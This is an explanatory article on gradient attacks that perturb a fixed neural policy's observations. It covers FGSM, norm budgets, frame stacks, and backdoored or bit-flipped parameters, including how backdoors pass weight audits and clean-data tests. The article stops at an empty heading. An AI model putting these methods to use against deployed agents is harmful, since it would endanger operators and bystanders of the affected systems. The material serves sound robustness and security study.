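# How gradient methods find small observation changes that mislead a fixed neural policy

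## What a neural policy computes and what the attacker changes

A neural policy is a neural network that turns an agent's observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, into an action. Most neural policies are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's parameters by trial and error until its actions bring a high reward. They can play video games, steer simulated cars and move robot arms. As with other neural networks, an attacker who can compute how the output depends on the input can often find a very small change to the input that produces a different output, without changing the network itself. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

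Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first found adversarial examples in image classifiers. Changes that a person could hardly see made the network name the wrong object. In 2017 Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied the idea to policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Behzadan and Munir did the same that year with an attack on game-playing networks, which *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) places slightly earlier.

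### One time step of an Atari agent

The Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, is a convenient example because a game in progress fits into very little memory. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software that connects learning agents to these games, reports that the console has 128 bytes of memory. Those bytes determine where the ball is, which way it is moving and what happens next. Games with a rotating paddle controller also need the paddle's current position, as *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) points out. This complete description of the game at one moment is the true state, written s.

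Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the first deep network to play Atari games from raw pixels in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They gave it the screen image but not the emulator's memory. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a palette of 128 colours, and a preprocessing step shrinks the image before it reaches the network. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) details a current version of this preprocessing, in which the emulator repeats each action for four frames. Because Atari sprites flicker, the code takes the brighter value of each pixel over the last two of those frames. It then converts the colours to grey with the formula 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B and resizes the image to 84 by 84 pixels.

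A single picture of Pong shows the ball but not its direction, so many different states look the same. The usual remedy is to stack the four most recent pictures, which span about a fifth of a second at 60 raw frames a second, enough to reveal motion. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) stacked three pictures of simulated robots so that the differences between them would show velocities. The Atari stack holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which Huang and colleagues scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This block of numbers is the observation, written o.

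The policy π maps that observation to an action. Its parameters θ are the weights of the network. In the 2013 agent, the network has two layers of image filters, a layer of 256 units, and an output layer with one unit for each action the game allows (between 4 and 18). The agent sends the selected action to the emulator, which updates its memory and draws a new screen. The reward for the step is the change in the score.

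The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, which here is one game from start to finish. Training algorithms usually use a discounted return, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of their attacks using the undiscounted return, averaged over ten games.

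### Where the perturbation enters

The attacker steps in between the observation and the network. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write the attacked step in a form that fits nearly all the work in this field:

o = h(s)  (the sensor or screen produces an observation of the true state)

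a = π(o + δ)  (the policy acts on the perturbed observation)

s′ ~ P(· | s, a)  (the environment draws the next true state from s and a)

The perturbation δ appears only in the middle line. In the last line, the environment moves on from the true state s, so δ affects the next state only through the action. Many papers treat the observation as the state and write the policy's input as s + δ. They also call δ a state perturbation, which is misleading because δ does not change s. In Pong, one of the perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed adds a fake ball below the real one. The emulator still contains only the real ball, on its original course, and the agent loses the point because its paddle is in the wrong place when that ball arrives.

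Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate the same separation with a car that plans its route from a satellite position. If the reported position is wrong, the car may drive into a wall, although the error changes neither the car's actual position nor the wall's. They contrast this with two older lines of research in which the agent still observes the true state. One varies the environment, for instance the mass or length of a robot's parts, and the other adds an opponent whose actions alter the game.

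In a three-state example from the same paper, a policy that is optimal without an attacker earns zero total reward when an adversary changes only its observations. The adversary shows the agent the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others. A policy that picks actions at random keeps its modest reward because it doesn't use the observation. The attack works because the optimal policy depends on what it observes, and a policy that didn't would be of little use for most tasks. Zhang and colleagues also note that a fixed policy and a fixed rule for perturbing observations together form a single new policy, so attacking an expert has the same effect on the environment as replacing it with a worse policy.

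In the car example, a satellite position that is off by ten metres looks exactly like a correct reading for another place, so no policy could detect the error from that reading alone. A Pong image in which every pixel's value has changed by a thousandth of its range still shows the ball where it is, so the mistake lies in how the network processes the image. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions. The true state in that paper is a short list of robot and object positions, observed through a camera image. Its theory allows only superficial perturbations, which neither move the robot in the image nor make its position ambiguous, so an ideal decoder could still recover the true state.

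The rest of the set-up has hardly changed since 2017. In *WMAttack* (2026), a study of agents that contain a world model, the attacker may alter the images that reach the agent but not the environment's rules, the reward or the network's parameters. Returns fall only because the altered images lead the agent to act differently.

### Three kinds of output

What counts as a successful perturbation depends on what the network puts out.

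Many policies output a probability for each action, and the agent picks its action at random according to those probabilities. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a typical example, has n + 1 output units for a game with n actions. The first n produce raw scores z₁ to zₙ, which the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), converts into probabilities that add up to one. The remaining unit estimates how much reward is still to come. Any shift of probability from a good action to a bad one helps an attacker against such a policy, even if the good action remains the most likely.

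A deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced, instead outputs a Q-value for each action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent always takes the action with the largest Q-value. Suppose the values are 2.1 for "up", 2.0 for "stay" and 0.4 for "down". A perturbation that lowers all three by 1 has no effect, but one that lowers only the first by 0.2 changes the action to "stay". Almost every tiny change to the input leaves the selected action the same, so the action's derivative is zero and a gradient attack can't use it. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax when they computed the attack, while the agent still took the action with the largest value.

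Robots need a third form of output, a vector of continuous controls such as the torque at each joint, or the steering, acceleration and braking of a car. Lillicrap and colleagues explain that listing separate actions would produce too many combinations. An arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations even with only three settings per joint, and fine movements need many more settings. Their network therefore outputs the torques directly. This output contains no ranking of actions for the attacker to change. Almost any change to the observation shifts the torques a little, so an attack succeeds only if the shift does harm.

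To answer that question, an attacker can use a critic, a network that estimates the return that follows from an action in a state. In a DQN the critic and the policy are the same network, because the policy picks the action with the largest output. With continuous controls, finding the largest Q-value would mean solving an optimisation problem at every time step, so Lillicrap and colleagues trained two networks: an actor, which outputs the controls, and a critic, which scores them. (Some critics, like the extra unit in the Atari network above, estimate only the value of the state, V(s), not of a particular action.) The critic guides the actor's training, but the agent can run without it afterwards. An attacker who has the critic can use it against the actor. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an attack on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.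 The attack traces the critic's estimate back through the actor to the observation to find the direction of change that most reduces the expected return.

The accuracy of a critic's estimate depends on how well the critic was trained, and the estimate may not be on the same scale as the score. For example, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so large and small gains count the same in their agents' Q-values.

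### The input gradient

Training and attack both work with a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's output is from some target y. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, put the two problems next to each other. In the notation used here they are:

training: choose θ to minimise L(θ, o, y)

attack: choose δ to maximise L(θ, o + δ, y), with δ restricted to small changes

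A training update holds the data constant and changes the parameters by the rule θ ← θ − α∇θL, where α is a small step size and ∇θL, the parameter gradient, lists the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. The attacker is assumed to be unable to change the parameters, so an attack instead changes the observation in a direction that raises the loss. The attacker finds this direction from the input gradient ∇ₒL, which lists the derivative of the loss with respect to every number in the observation. Computing the loss requires a target y, but the attacker has no labeled correct action to use. Huang and colleagues used the action that the policy already ranked highest, assuming that a well-trained agent is usually right.

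Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in neural networks, can compute both the weight gradients and the input gradient in one pass. Each layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. Backpropagation goes through the layers in reverse. At each layer, it starts with a vector g, the derivative of the loss with respect to Wh, and computes two products. The product ghᵀ is the gradient for that layer's weights, and Wᵀg is the derivative with respect to h, which backpropagation uses in the layer below. At the first layer, h is the observation, so Wᵀg is the input gradient. An attacker uses this gradient, which training doesn't need, and discards the weight gradients.

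A policy with a single line of arithmetic shows the symmetry. Let the agent move right with probability p = σ(wᵀo), where w is a list of weights, wᵀo is the weighted sum of the observation's entries, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. If "right" is the correct action, the usual loss is L = −log p, and its two derivatives are

∂L/∂w = −(1 − p) o

∂L/∂o = −(1 − p) w

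The expressions differ only in that the observation and the weights are swapped. Take w = (1, −2, 1) and o = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1). The weighted sum is 0.3 and p is 0.57. A training step with α = 1 adds a multiple of o to the weights and raises p to 0.62. An attacker keeps w fixed and shifts each entry of o by 0.1 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, which gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.0). The weighted sum drops to −0.1 and p to 0.48, so the policy now favours "left".

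With three inputs, the change had to be fairly large. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why it can be tiny when there are many inputs. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have an average size of m, the weighted sum changes by εmn. Changing each of the 28,224 numbers in the Atari stack by one thousandth in these directions shifts the sum by about 28 times the size of an average weight. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel, so an attacker needs the gradient to choose the direction of each change.

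A deep network is nonlinear, so its input gradient describes its behaviour only near the current observation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are still close enough to linear over short distances for one gradient to be useful, and they based the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, on this argument. The gradient also changes from one observation to the next, so some attacks, such as that of Fan and colleagues, start a new search at every control step.

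## The assumption that the attacker cannot alter the parameters

To compute an input gradient, an attacker has to know a network's parameters but does not have to change them. Most research on misleading neural policies therefore assumes an attacker who can read the parameters and cannot alter them. This is the core of the fixed-parameter threat model, a threat model being a statement of what an attacker knows and can do. For a gradient attack on a policy, the terms are usually these:

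- What the attacker can read: the policy's architecture and parameters, the current observation, and in many papers the agent's memory of earlier observations.
- What the attacker can write: the observation on its way to the policy, up to a limit on the size of the change. The parameters, the training data, the code, the reward and the environment are out of reach.
- When the attacker acts: after training has ended, at some or all time steps of an episode, before the policy processes the observation.

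Some papers limit the attacker further. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) do not let the attacker reset the game or return to an earlier moment. They also exclude crude changes, such as swapping one video frame for another, because a person or monitoring program would easily notice them.

Researchers call such attacks white-box, a term that describes what the attacker knows about the system and doesn't imply any power to change it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers' knowledge and capabilities separately. The capabilities include "testing data control", which means adding perturbations to the inputs of a deployed model, and "model control", which means taking over its parameters.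 The usual attacker of a policy has detailed knowledge and testing data control but no model control. In NIST's taxonomy, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and one who knows only the model and its parameters is "gray-box". Papers on policies generally call both white-box.

It may seem odd that somebody could read a network's parameters without being able to change them. The simplest case is a model whose developers have published its parameters in a file, called a checkpoint. Anyone can download the file and compute gradients on their own copy, while the victim's copy stays as it was. Tekgul and Marchal's attacker works in a similar way, by copying the victim's network into a separate agent and computing the perturbations there. (Some attackers manage without read access, by training a substitute network or by querying the victim.)

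### Why researchers hold the parameters fixed

Tekgul and Marchal argue that an attacker who could rewrite the agent's memory would not need perturbations, because they could destroy the agent's performance directly. This is hard to dispute if the attacker only wants sabotage. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) ruined an image classifier by changing a single bit of its parameters in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU).

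The argument is weaker if the attacker wants to stay unnoticed, because a policy with ruined parameters also fails when its owner tests it. Some attackers therefore install a backdoor by altering the parameters so that the model behaves normally until a particular mark, the trigger, appears in its input. They then have to alter the input as well. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment. An attacker with write access to the parameters may therefore still have reason to tamper with observations, but doesn't need to search for a perturbation, since they can choose a trigger and make the network respond to it.

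Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), whose *CopyCAT* attack adds precomputed masks to the screen image, place the attacker at the interface between environment and agent, where they consider the system most vulnerable. They argue that write access to the agent's inner workings is too strong an assumption for realistic settings, but they give no figures on how often real attackers gain such access. The plausibility of their argument depends on the deployment. Passers-by can put things in front of a delivery robot's camera, while its parameters sit on a computer that the owner can lock. But the parameters may be the easier target if the owner downloaded them from a stranger or runs them on a rented GPU that other customers share.

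Holding the parameters fixed also helps show what caused the damage. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) printed a natural-looking image and placed it in front of a real robot arm, keeping the policy's weights and the written instruction the same. The printed image was the only intervention, so any change in the arm's behaviour had to come from the policy's response to it.

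Even when the attacker cannot alter the parameters, a patch could do harm simply because it is an unfamiliar object in the scene. In simulated tasks, Han and colleagues recorded an average "attack success rate" of 23.5% with no patch at all, evidently because the robot sometimes fails unaided. An ordinary patch raised the rate to 39.5%, and one optimised with the policy's gradients raised it to 100%. Fixing the weights narrows the cause down to the input, but the comparison with an ordinary patch is needed to show how much of the effect is due to the optimisation.

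Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, ran the opposite comparison, holding the trigger constant and varying the world model's parameters. With a clean world model, a simulated walking robot had a return of 940 whether or not the trigger was visible. With a backdoored one, its return fell from 961 to 42 when the trigger appeared. The altered parameters therefore caused the robot's failure.

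An observation attack leaves the weights unchanged, so an audit for tampering finds nothing afterward. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its attack on a world-model planner, where any check of the weights passes by construction. Such a check might compare the deployed file with a trusted copy or measure how well the model does on clean data. Unmodified weights are no evidence that a policy is safe, because the sensitivity to small input changes is present in the weights as trained. The owner could find this sensitivity by running gradient attacks on the policy before deploying it.

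The last reason for this assumption is mathematical. When the parameters are fixed, every gradient step works on the same function, so the progress made in one step still counts in the next. Changing the parameters during the search would make earlier gradients out of date.

Zhang and colleagues rely on this assumption in their theory. Since the network is frozen at test time, they can treat the attacker as a fixed rule that always responds to a given state with the same perturbation. They prove that for any fixed policy, the return under the strongest such attacker is well defined, and that repeatedly updating an estimate of this return converges to it. If the policy may change too, an optimal policy may not exist. In one of their examples, no policy is best in every state when each policy faces its own strongest attacker.

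The same assumption simplifies training in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019), where the attacker controls the victim's opponent in a two-player game between simulated robots. Because the victim is fixed, its reactions are part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary single-player learning problem instead of having to adapt to an opponent that is also learning. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims. Gleave and colleagues also argue that the assumption is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

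### The frame-stack problem

An attack can leave every parameter as it was and still require write access to the agent. The clearest example is the Atari agent's stack of four frames. Let xₜ be the frame that arrives at time t. The policy's input is then

oₜ = [xₜ, xₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₃]

Only xₜ is new. The other three frames are already in the agent's memory when xₜ arrives.

Huang and colleagues differentiated the loss with respect to the whole stack of four frames and perturbed all of them. In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin point out that an attacker could do this only by changing the agent's memory. An attacker who sits between the screen and the agent can alter a frame as it passes, but not after the agent has stored it. In their terms, Huang and colleagues attacked the state (the stack) rather than an observation (a single frame).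 Tekgul and Marchal add that the agent may have stored clean frames before the attacker has finished computing the perturbation.

The limit on the size of the perturbation may fail as well. Each frame stays in the stack for four time steps, first as the newest and finally as the oldest. If the attack computes a new perturbation for the whole stack at every step, it perturbs the same frame four times:

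xₜ + δ¹ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴

Here δ¹ is the change made when the frame is newest, and δ⁴ is the change made when it is oldest. If each of the four changes alters a pixel by at most ε, the total can reach 4ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel could end up 0.04 away from its true value.

Hussenot and colleagues note that whether this happens depends on the implementation. The changes add up if the program writes the perturbed frames back into the agent's memory. If it perturbs a temporary copy of the stack, every input stays within the limit, but the policy receives a different version of the same frame on each of four successive steps. An attacker outside the agent could not cause this.

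Hussenot and colleagues therefore compute the gradient only with respect to the newest frame:

∇ₓₜ L(θ, [xₜ, x̃ₜ₋₁, x̃ₜ₋₂, x̃ₜ₋₃], y)

The tilde marks a frame that the attacker perturbed when it first arrived. The agent stored that frame in its memory as usual, and the frame stays there unchanged. Each frame now receives one perturbation within the limit, and the attacker never writes to the agent's memory.

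This restriction somewhat weakens the attack, because the attacker can change only 84 × 84 = 7,056 numbers at each step instead of 28,224. In a linear policy with weights of similar size on all four frames, changes within the same limit can shift the weighted sum by only a quarter as much. The older perturbations are still in the input, but the attacker computed them to influence earlier decisions.

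The weaker attack, which doesn't require access to the policy's memory, still misled the policy in Space Invaders, the game that Hussenot and colleagues tested. They attacked a DQN and Rainbow, an improved descendant of it. On a grey scale from 0 to 255, a perturbation limit of 0.1 cut the average return by more than half, and a limit of 0.2 reduced the agents to the level of random play. Random noise had much less effect.

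These limits are well below one grey level, though. In an image file that stores whole numbers, rounding would remove a change of 0.2 per pixel. The experiment shows how sensitive the networks are, but not whether an attacker could deliver the same perturbation through an ordinary video signal.

In the *CopyCAT* experiments, Hussenot and colleagues applied the same restriction to Huang and colleagues' method, so both attacks changed one frame at a time. One of Tekgul and Marchal's attacks avoids the problem by adding the same perturbation to every frame. The attacker can add it to each frame once, when the frame arrives, and it remains correct as the frame moves down the stack.

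The same check is useful for any policy that keeps a record of past inputs, because a paper may state that the weights were unchanged and still let its attacker do something that nobody outside the agent could do.

### Attacks that do change the parameters

Other researchers study attackers who can influence the parameters, and their work shows what the fixed-parameter assumption leaves out.

One way to alter the parameters is to interfere with training. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in agents learning Atari games. Their stronger attacker is a company that trains the agent for a customer and can tamper with the observations, actions and rewards during training. Their weaker attacker supplies only the training environment and can tamper with the observations and rewards. Neither can change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm. Attacks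 aimed at a specific action needed to poison only 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The resulting agents played about as well as normal ones until the trigger appeared. Existing defences helped little because they were designed for classifiers.

A dishonest supplier can also publish a checkpoint altered to contain a backdoor. Riaño and colleagues studied the case of a customer who downloads a world model and uses it to train or run a robot controller. The customer's own data, goal and code are clean, and the supplier has no further access after the release. The backdoor still affects the controller, because the controller learns or plans from the altered model's predictions.

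Riaño and colleagues also ran checks that a careful customer might run, comparing four backdoored checkpoints with seven clean ones. Three of the four fell within the normal range on every measure, such as the error in predicting the next image, but the fourth was a clear outlier. Retraining on clean data did not reliably fix the problem. After moderate retraining, the walking robot's return was 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. More aggressive retraining removed the difference but left both returns at about 650 to 670.

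Parameters can also change after the owner has checked and loaded them. Rowhammer is a hardware weakness in which heavy access to some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring ones. *GPUHammer* describes the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU, with up to eight bit flips on an A6000 card. Lin and colleagues warn that one user of a shared GPU could use Rowhammer to tamper with another user's data.

SecurityWeek reported that one flipped bit could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The flip changed the exponent of a single weight, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. The exponent sets a number's order of magnitude, so flipping one of its bits can make an ordinary weight enormous. NVIDIA confirmed the findings and referred customers to error-correcting memory. The tests used classifiers, but a policy's weights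 are stored in the same kind of memory.

The table compares these attacks with an observation attack. The last column gives the closest class in NIST's taxonomy.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | What a weight audit would show | NIST class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation perturbation | The input to a finished policy | During an episode | No change | Evasion |
| Poisoned training (Kiourti and colleagues) | Observations, rewards and sometimes actions during training | Before the policy is finished | No mismatch, as no clean original exists; normal scores on clean inputs | Backdoor poisoning |
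| Backdoored checkpoint (Riaño and colleagues) | The parameters of a world model | Before its release | A match with the published file, which is itself the altered one; clean-data tests exposed one of four | Model poisoning, in the supply chain |
| Bit flips (Lin and colleagues) | Parameters in GPU memory | While the model is running | An intact file on disk, but a different copy in memory | None; an attack on the platform |

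Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning three times in their taxonomy, because it can make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, or enter through a supplier. Bit flips are harder to classify. Their effect resembles model poisoning, since the attacker controls the parameters, but the taxonomy places poisoning in training or the supply chain. It leaves attacks on the computing platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, where bit flips, as memory faults, seem to belong.

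Comparing a checkpoint file with a trusted original would expose changes an intruder later made on the owner's disk, but not a backdoor that was there from the beginning. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that inspect the model itself for backdoors, but most of these assume an image classifier and a fixed trigger pattern. One of the methods requires training thousands of additional models for comparison.

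### Objections

Gleave and colleagues accept that the victim's parameters are fixed but doubt that an attacker can edit the victim's observations. Pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by physical means, so they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear from the image. Similarly, a trader can send orders that appear in a competitor's market data but cannot rewrite a third party's orders.

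Their attacker instead misleads the victim through another player's movements. In one game, the victim is a simulated humanoid that has to run past a blocker. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the games. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up and mostly lay on the ground in odd positions. When the researchers hid the blocker from the victim by replacing the blocker's position with a constant value, the victim won 99% of the games against the same adversary. The blocker had therefore been winning almost entirely because of what the victim observed, rather than by getting in its way.

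*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this line of work to teams of cooperating agents. It criticises an earlier attack that took over a member of the team, because the team's failure might have come from deception or simply from the loss of a teammate. In the paper's own experiments, having one member act at random sharply raised the failure rate. The ordinary patch addressed the same difficulty in the robot experiments.

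The objection is strong against attacks that change every pixel by a tiny amount, because such an attacker needs access to the camera, the connection behind it or a stored image. Han and colleagues avoid this requirement with a printed patch, which only has to be in the camera's view. The patch may contain any image, so the perturbation no longer has to be small. Pixel-level attacks are also useful when there is no attacker. Zhang and colleagues point out that the adversary can represent the worst case of ordinary measurement error, so an engineer can use the result to judge how bad the effects of a sensor fault of a given size could be.

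When an agent continues to learn after deployment, an attacker who can alter only its observations can also change its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in machine-learning systems that monitor industrial plants for attacks. Operators often retrain these systems on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time. An attacker can feed false sensor readings into this data, and the retrained detector then misses the real attack. Riaño and colleagues cite a comparable attack on a world model that is still updating.

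How much this matters for a gradient attack depends on how long the parameters must stay the same. An attack that computes a new perturbation for every frame needs them fixed for only a fraction of a second, a condition almost any agent meets. A perturbation computed a week ago may no longer mislead a policy that has learned since.

Further training doesn't necessarily make a policy safe. Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against a particular adversary, and it became resistant to that adversary. They then froze the victim again, repeated the attack, and found a new adversary that beat it. This one won in a different way, by physically interfering with the victim, so they suggest that repeated rounds of attack and training might protect against a wider range of opponents.

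The remaining objection is that attackers can alter parameters in practice, as backdoored checkpoints and bit flips demonstrate, and a security team that considered only perturbed observations would overlook these attacks. But the two kinds of attack require largely different defenses. Error-correcting memory guards against flipped bits, and careful sourcing of checkpoints reduces the risk of a backdoor, but neither makes a policy less sensitive to a perturbed image. Conversely, a policy that withstands every small perturbation of its observations can still fail if somebody changes its weights.

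### A claim about the world or a limit on the question

The fixed-parameter assumption is true of some attackers and false of others. It holds for a stranger who has downloaded a public robot policy and can put an object in front of a robot that runs it, but not for a dishonest supplier or another customer on a shared GPU. The arguments about what realistic attackers can do therefore support the assumption only for particular deployments. The arguments about finding causes and having a stable function to optimise apply to every deployment, but they are reasons for studying the problem in this form, not evidence of how attackers behave.

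The assumption limits the question to what an attacker can do through a network's input while its parameters stay as trained. An attacker who can also change the parameters keeps every option they had before, so a policy that fails against input changes alone is no safer against this stronger attacker. A proof of safety, however, doesn't carry over to the stronger attacker. A certificate that no perturbation within the limit can change the policy's action applies to only one set of parameters, and a single flipped bit can invalidate it.

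## The norm limit and the one-step attack

An attacker who could change an observation without limit could replace it with a completely different picture, and nobody would be surprised if the policy then acted wrongly. Researchers therefore allow only small changes, and they need a definition of "small" that a program can check. They usually choose a p-norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a budget ε, which is the largest size allowed at one time step. The attacker may then show the policy any input in the set

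B(s) = {s′ : ‖s′ − s‖ₚ ≤ ε}

Zhang and colleagues use this definition with p = ∞. The perturbation δ = s′ − s, where s is the clean observation and s′ the perturbed one, must satisfy ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Schott and colleagues describe two ways to set up the attacker's problem. The attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output, or can fix ε and look for the perturbation within that limit with the largest effect on the output. Most attacks on policies fix ε. An episode contains hundreds of observations, and using a single limit for all of them makes it easy to plot the return against perturbation size.

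### What each norm permits

For a perturbation with d entries, the p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit p = ∞ only that entry counts. Three values of p are common:

- With p = ∞, the norm is the largest single change. The attacker may change every pixel, as long as none of them moves by more than ε.
- With p = 2, the norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. Changing one pixel by 0.1 uses as much of the budget as changing a hundred pixels by 0.01 each.
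- With p = 1, the norm is the sum of all the changes. Changing one pixel by 0.1 costs the same as changing ten pixels by 0.01 each, so a few large changes are relatively cheap.

For an observation with two entries, the allowed perturbations form a square for p = ∞, a disc for p = 2 and a diamond for p = 1. If ε is the same for all three, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square. The same ε is therefore a tighter limit under the 1-norm than under the ∞-norm, and the difference grows with the number of entries.

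### Units and valid values

The meaning of a given ε also depends on the units of the input. Huang and colleagues scaled pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so their ε = 0.001 is a thousandth of the range from black to white. Hussenot and colleagues gave ε on the original scale from 0 to 255, where a budget of 0.1 equals about 0.0004 on the 0-to-1 scale. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three more conventions from common image-recognition software. They convert a stored pixel value i to i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, or i minus an average value, so one grey level is 0.0039, 0.0078 or 1, respectively.

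Robot observations mix angles, speeds and distances, so using a single limit for all of them needs justification. Zhang and colleagues applied the limit to normalised readings. Normalising usually means subtracting each reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so ε is then measured in standard deviations. Their values of ε ranged from 0.05 for a two-legged walking robot to 1.5 for an arm that has to reach a target. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations is large enough to turn a typical reading into an unusual one.

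Fan and colleagues instead applied the limit to the raw sensor values, before any normalisation inside the victim. If one entry is a position in metres and another a speed in metres per second, ε = 0.05 allows errors of five centimetres and five centimetres per second, which may differ greatly in importance. They chose ε separately for each environment, from 0.003 in a driving simulator to 0.20 for some simulated cars and drones.

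The perturbed input also has to be one that the sensor or software could produce. A pixel can't be darker than black, so Hussenot and colleagues clipped every attacked image to the range from 0 to 255. Clipping matters most when the clean values already lie at the ends of their range. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, studied simulated robots that navigate a grid. Each robot observes a window of five by five cells in three layers, which mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of the goal. All 75 entries are 0 or 1. Clipping therefore removes half of the interval around each entry, because an attacker can only lower a 1 or raise a 0. Entries that the attacker would have pushed the other way contribute nothing to the attack.

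### Deriving the one-step attack

The attacker wants the perturbation in the allowed set that raises the loss most. For a deep network this is a hard problem, but it becomes easy if the loss is replaced by a straight-line approximation around the clean observation:

L(θ, o + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, o, y) + g · δ

Here g = ∇ₒL is the input gradient, and g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d. The perturbation does not affect the first term, so the attacker only has to maximize g · δ.

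With p = ∞, each entry has its own limit, and the attacker can treat the entries one by one. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and its full size ε. The solution is

δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign(g) replaces every positive entry of the gradient with 1 and every negative entry with −1. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, ε‖g‖₁.

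With p = 2, g · δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. This product is largest when δ points in the same direction as the gradient g and has the maximum allowed length ε, so δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂ and the increase is ε‖g‖₂.

With p = 1, each unit of budget used on entry i raises the loss by |gᵢ|. The attacker does best to use the whole budget on the entry with the largest |gᵢ|, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖∞. In practice, a pixel can change only until it is fully black or white, so the attacker then moves on to the pixel with the next largest |gᵢ|, and so on until the budget is used up. Huang and colleagues implemented the 1-norm attack this way.

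The three results are cases of one rule. The largest possible increase under a p-norm limit is

max g · δ = ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The 1-norm and the ∞-norm are duals of each other, and the 2-norm is its own dual. The rule follows from Hölder's inequality, g · δ ≤ ‖g‖_q‖δ‖ₚ. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use it to measure how vulnerable a network is. To a first approximation, this requires only the size of the input gradient in the dual norm, not a search for an adversarial example.

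With p = ∞, an attacker can take the full step and then clip, and the result is still the best one for the linear approximation, because each pixel has its own limit. With p = 2, the pixels share one limit, so clipping some of them leaves unused room to change others more.

The method is fast because it needs only one gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its designers aimed for speed and did not try to find the smallest perturbation that works. How well it does depends on how straight the loss is over a distance of ε. For a model that is linear up to its final squashing function, the answer is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and an attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network trained to recognise all ten digits, the same budget produced an error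 rate of 89.4%, although the method is only approximate there. (The budget looks large, but the pixels in these images are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.)

### A worked example with four inputs

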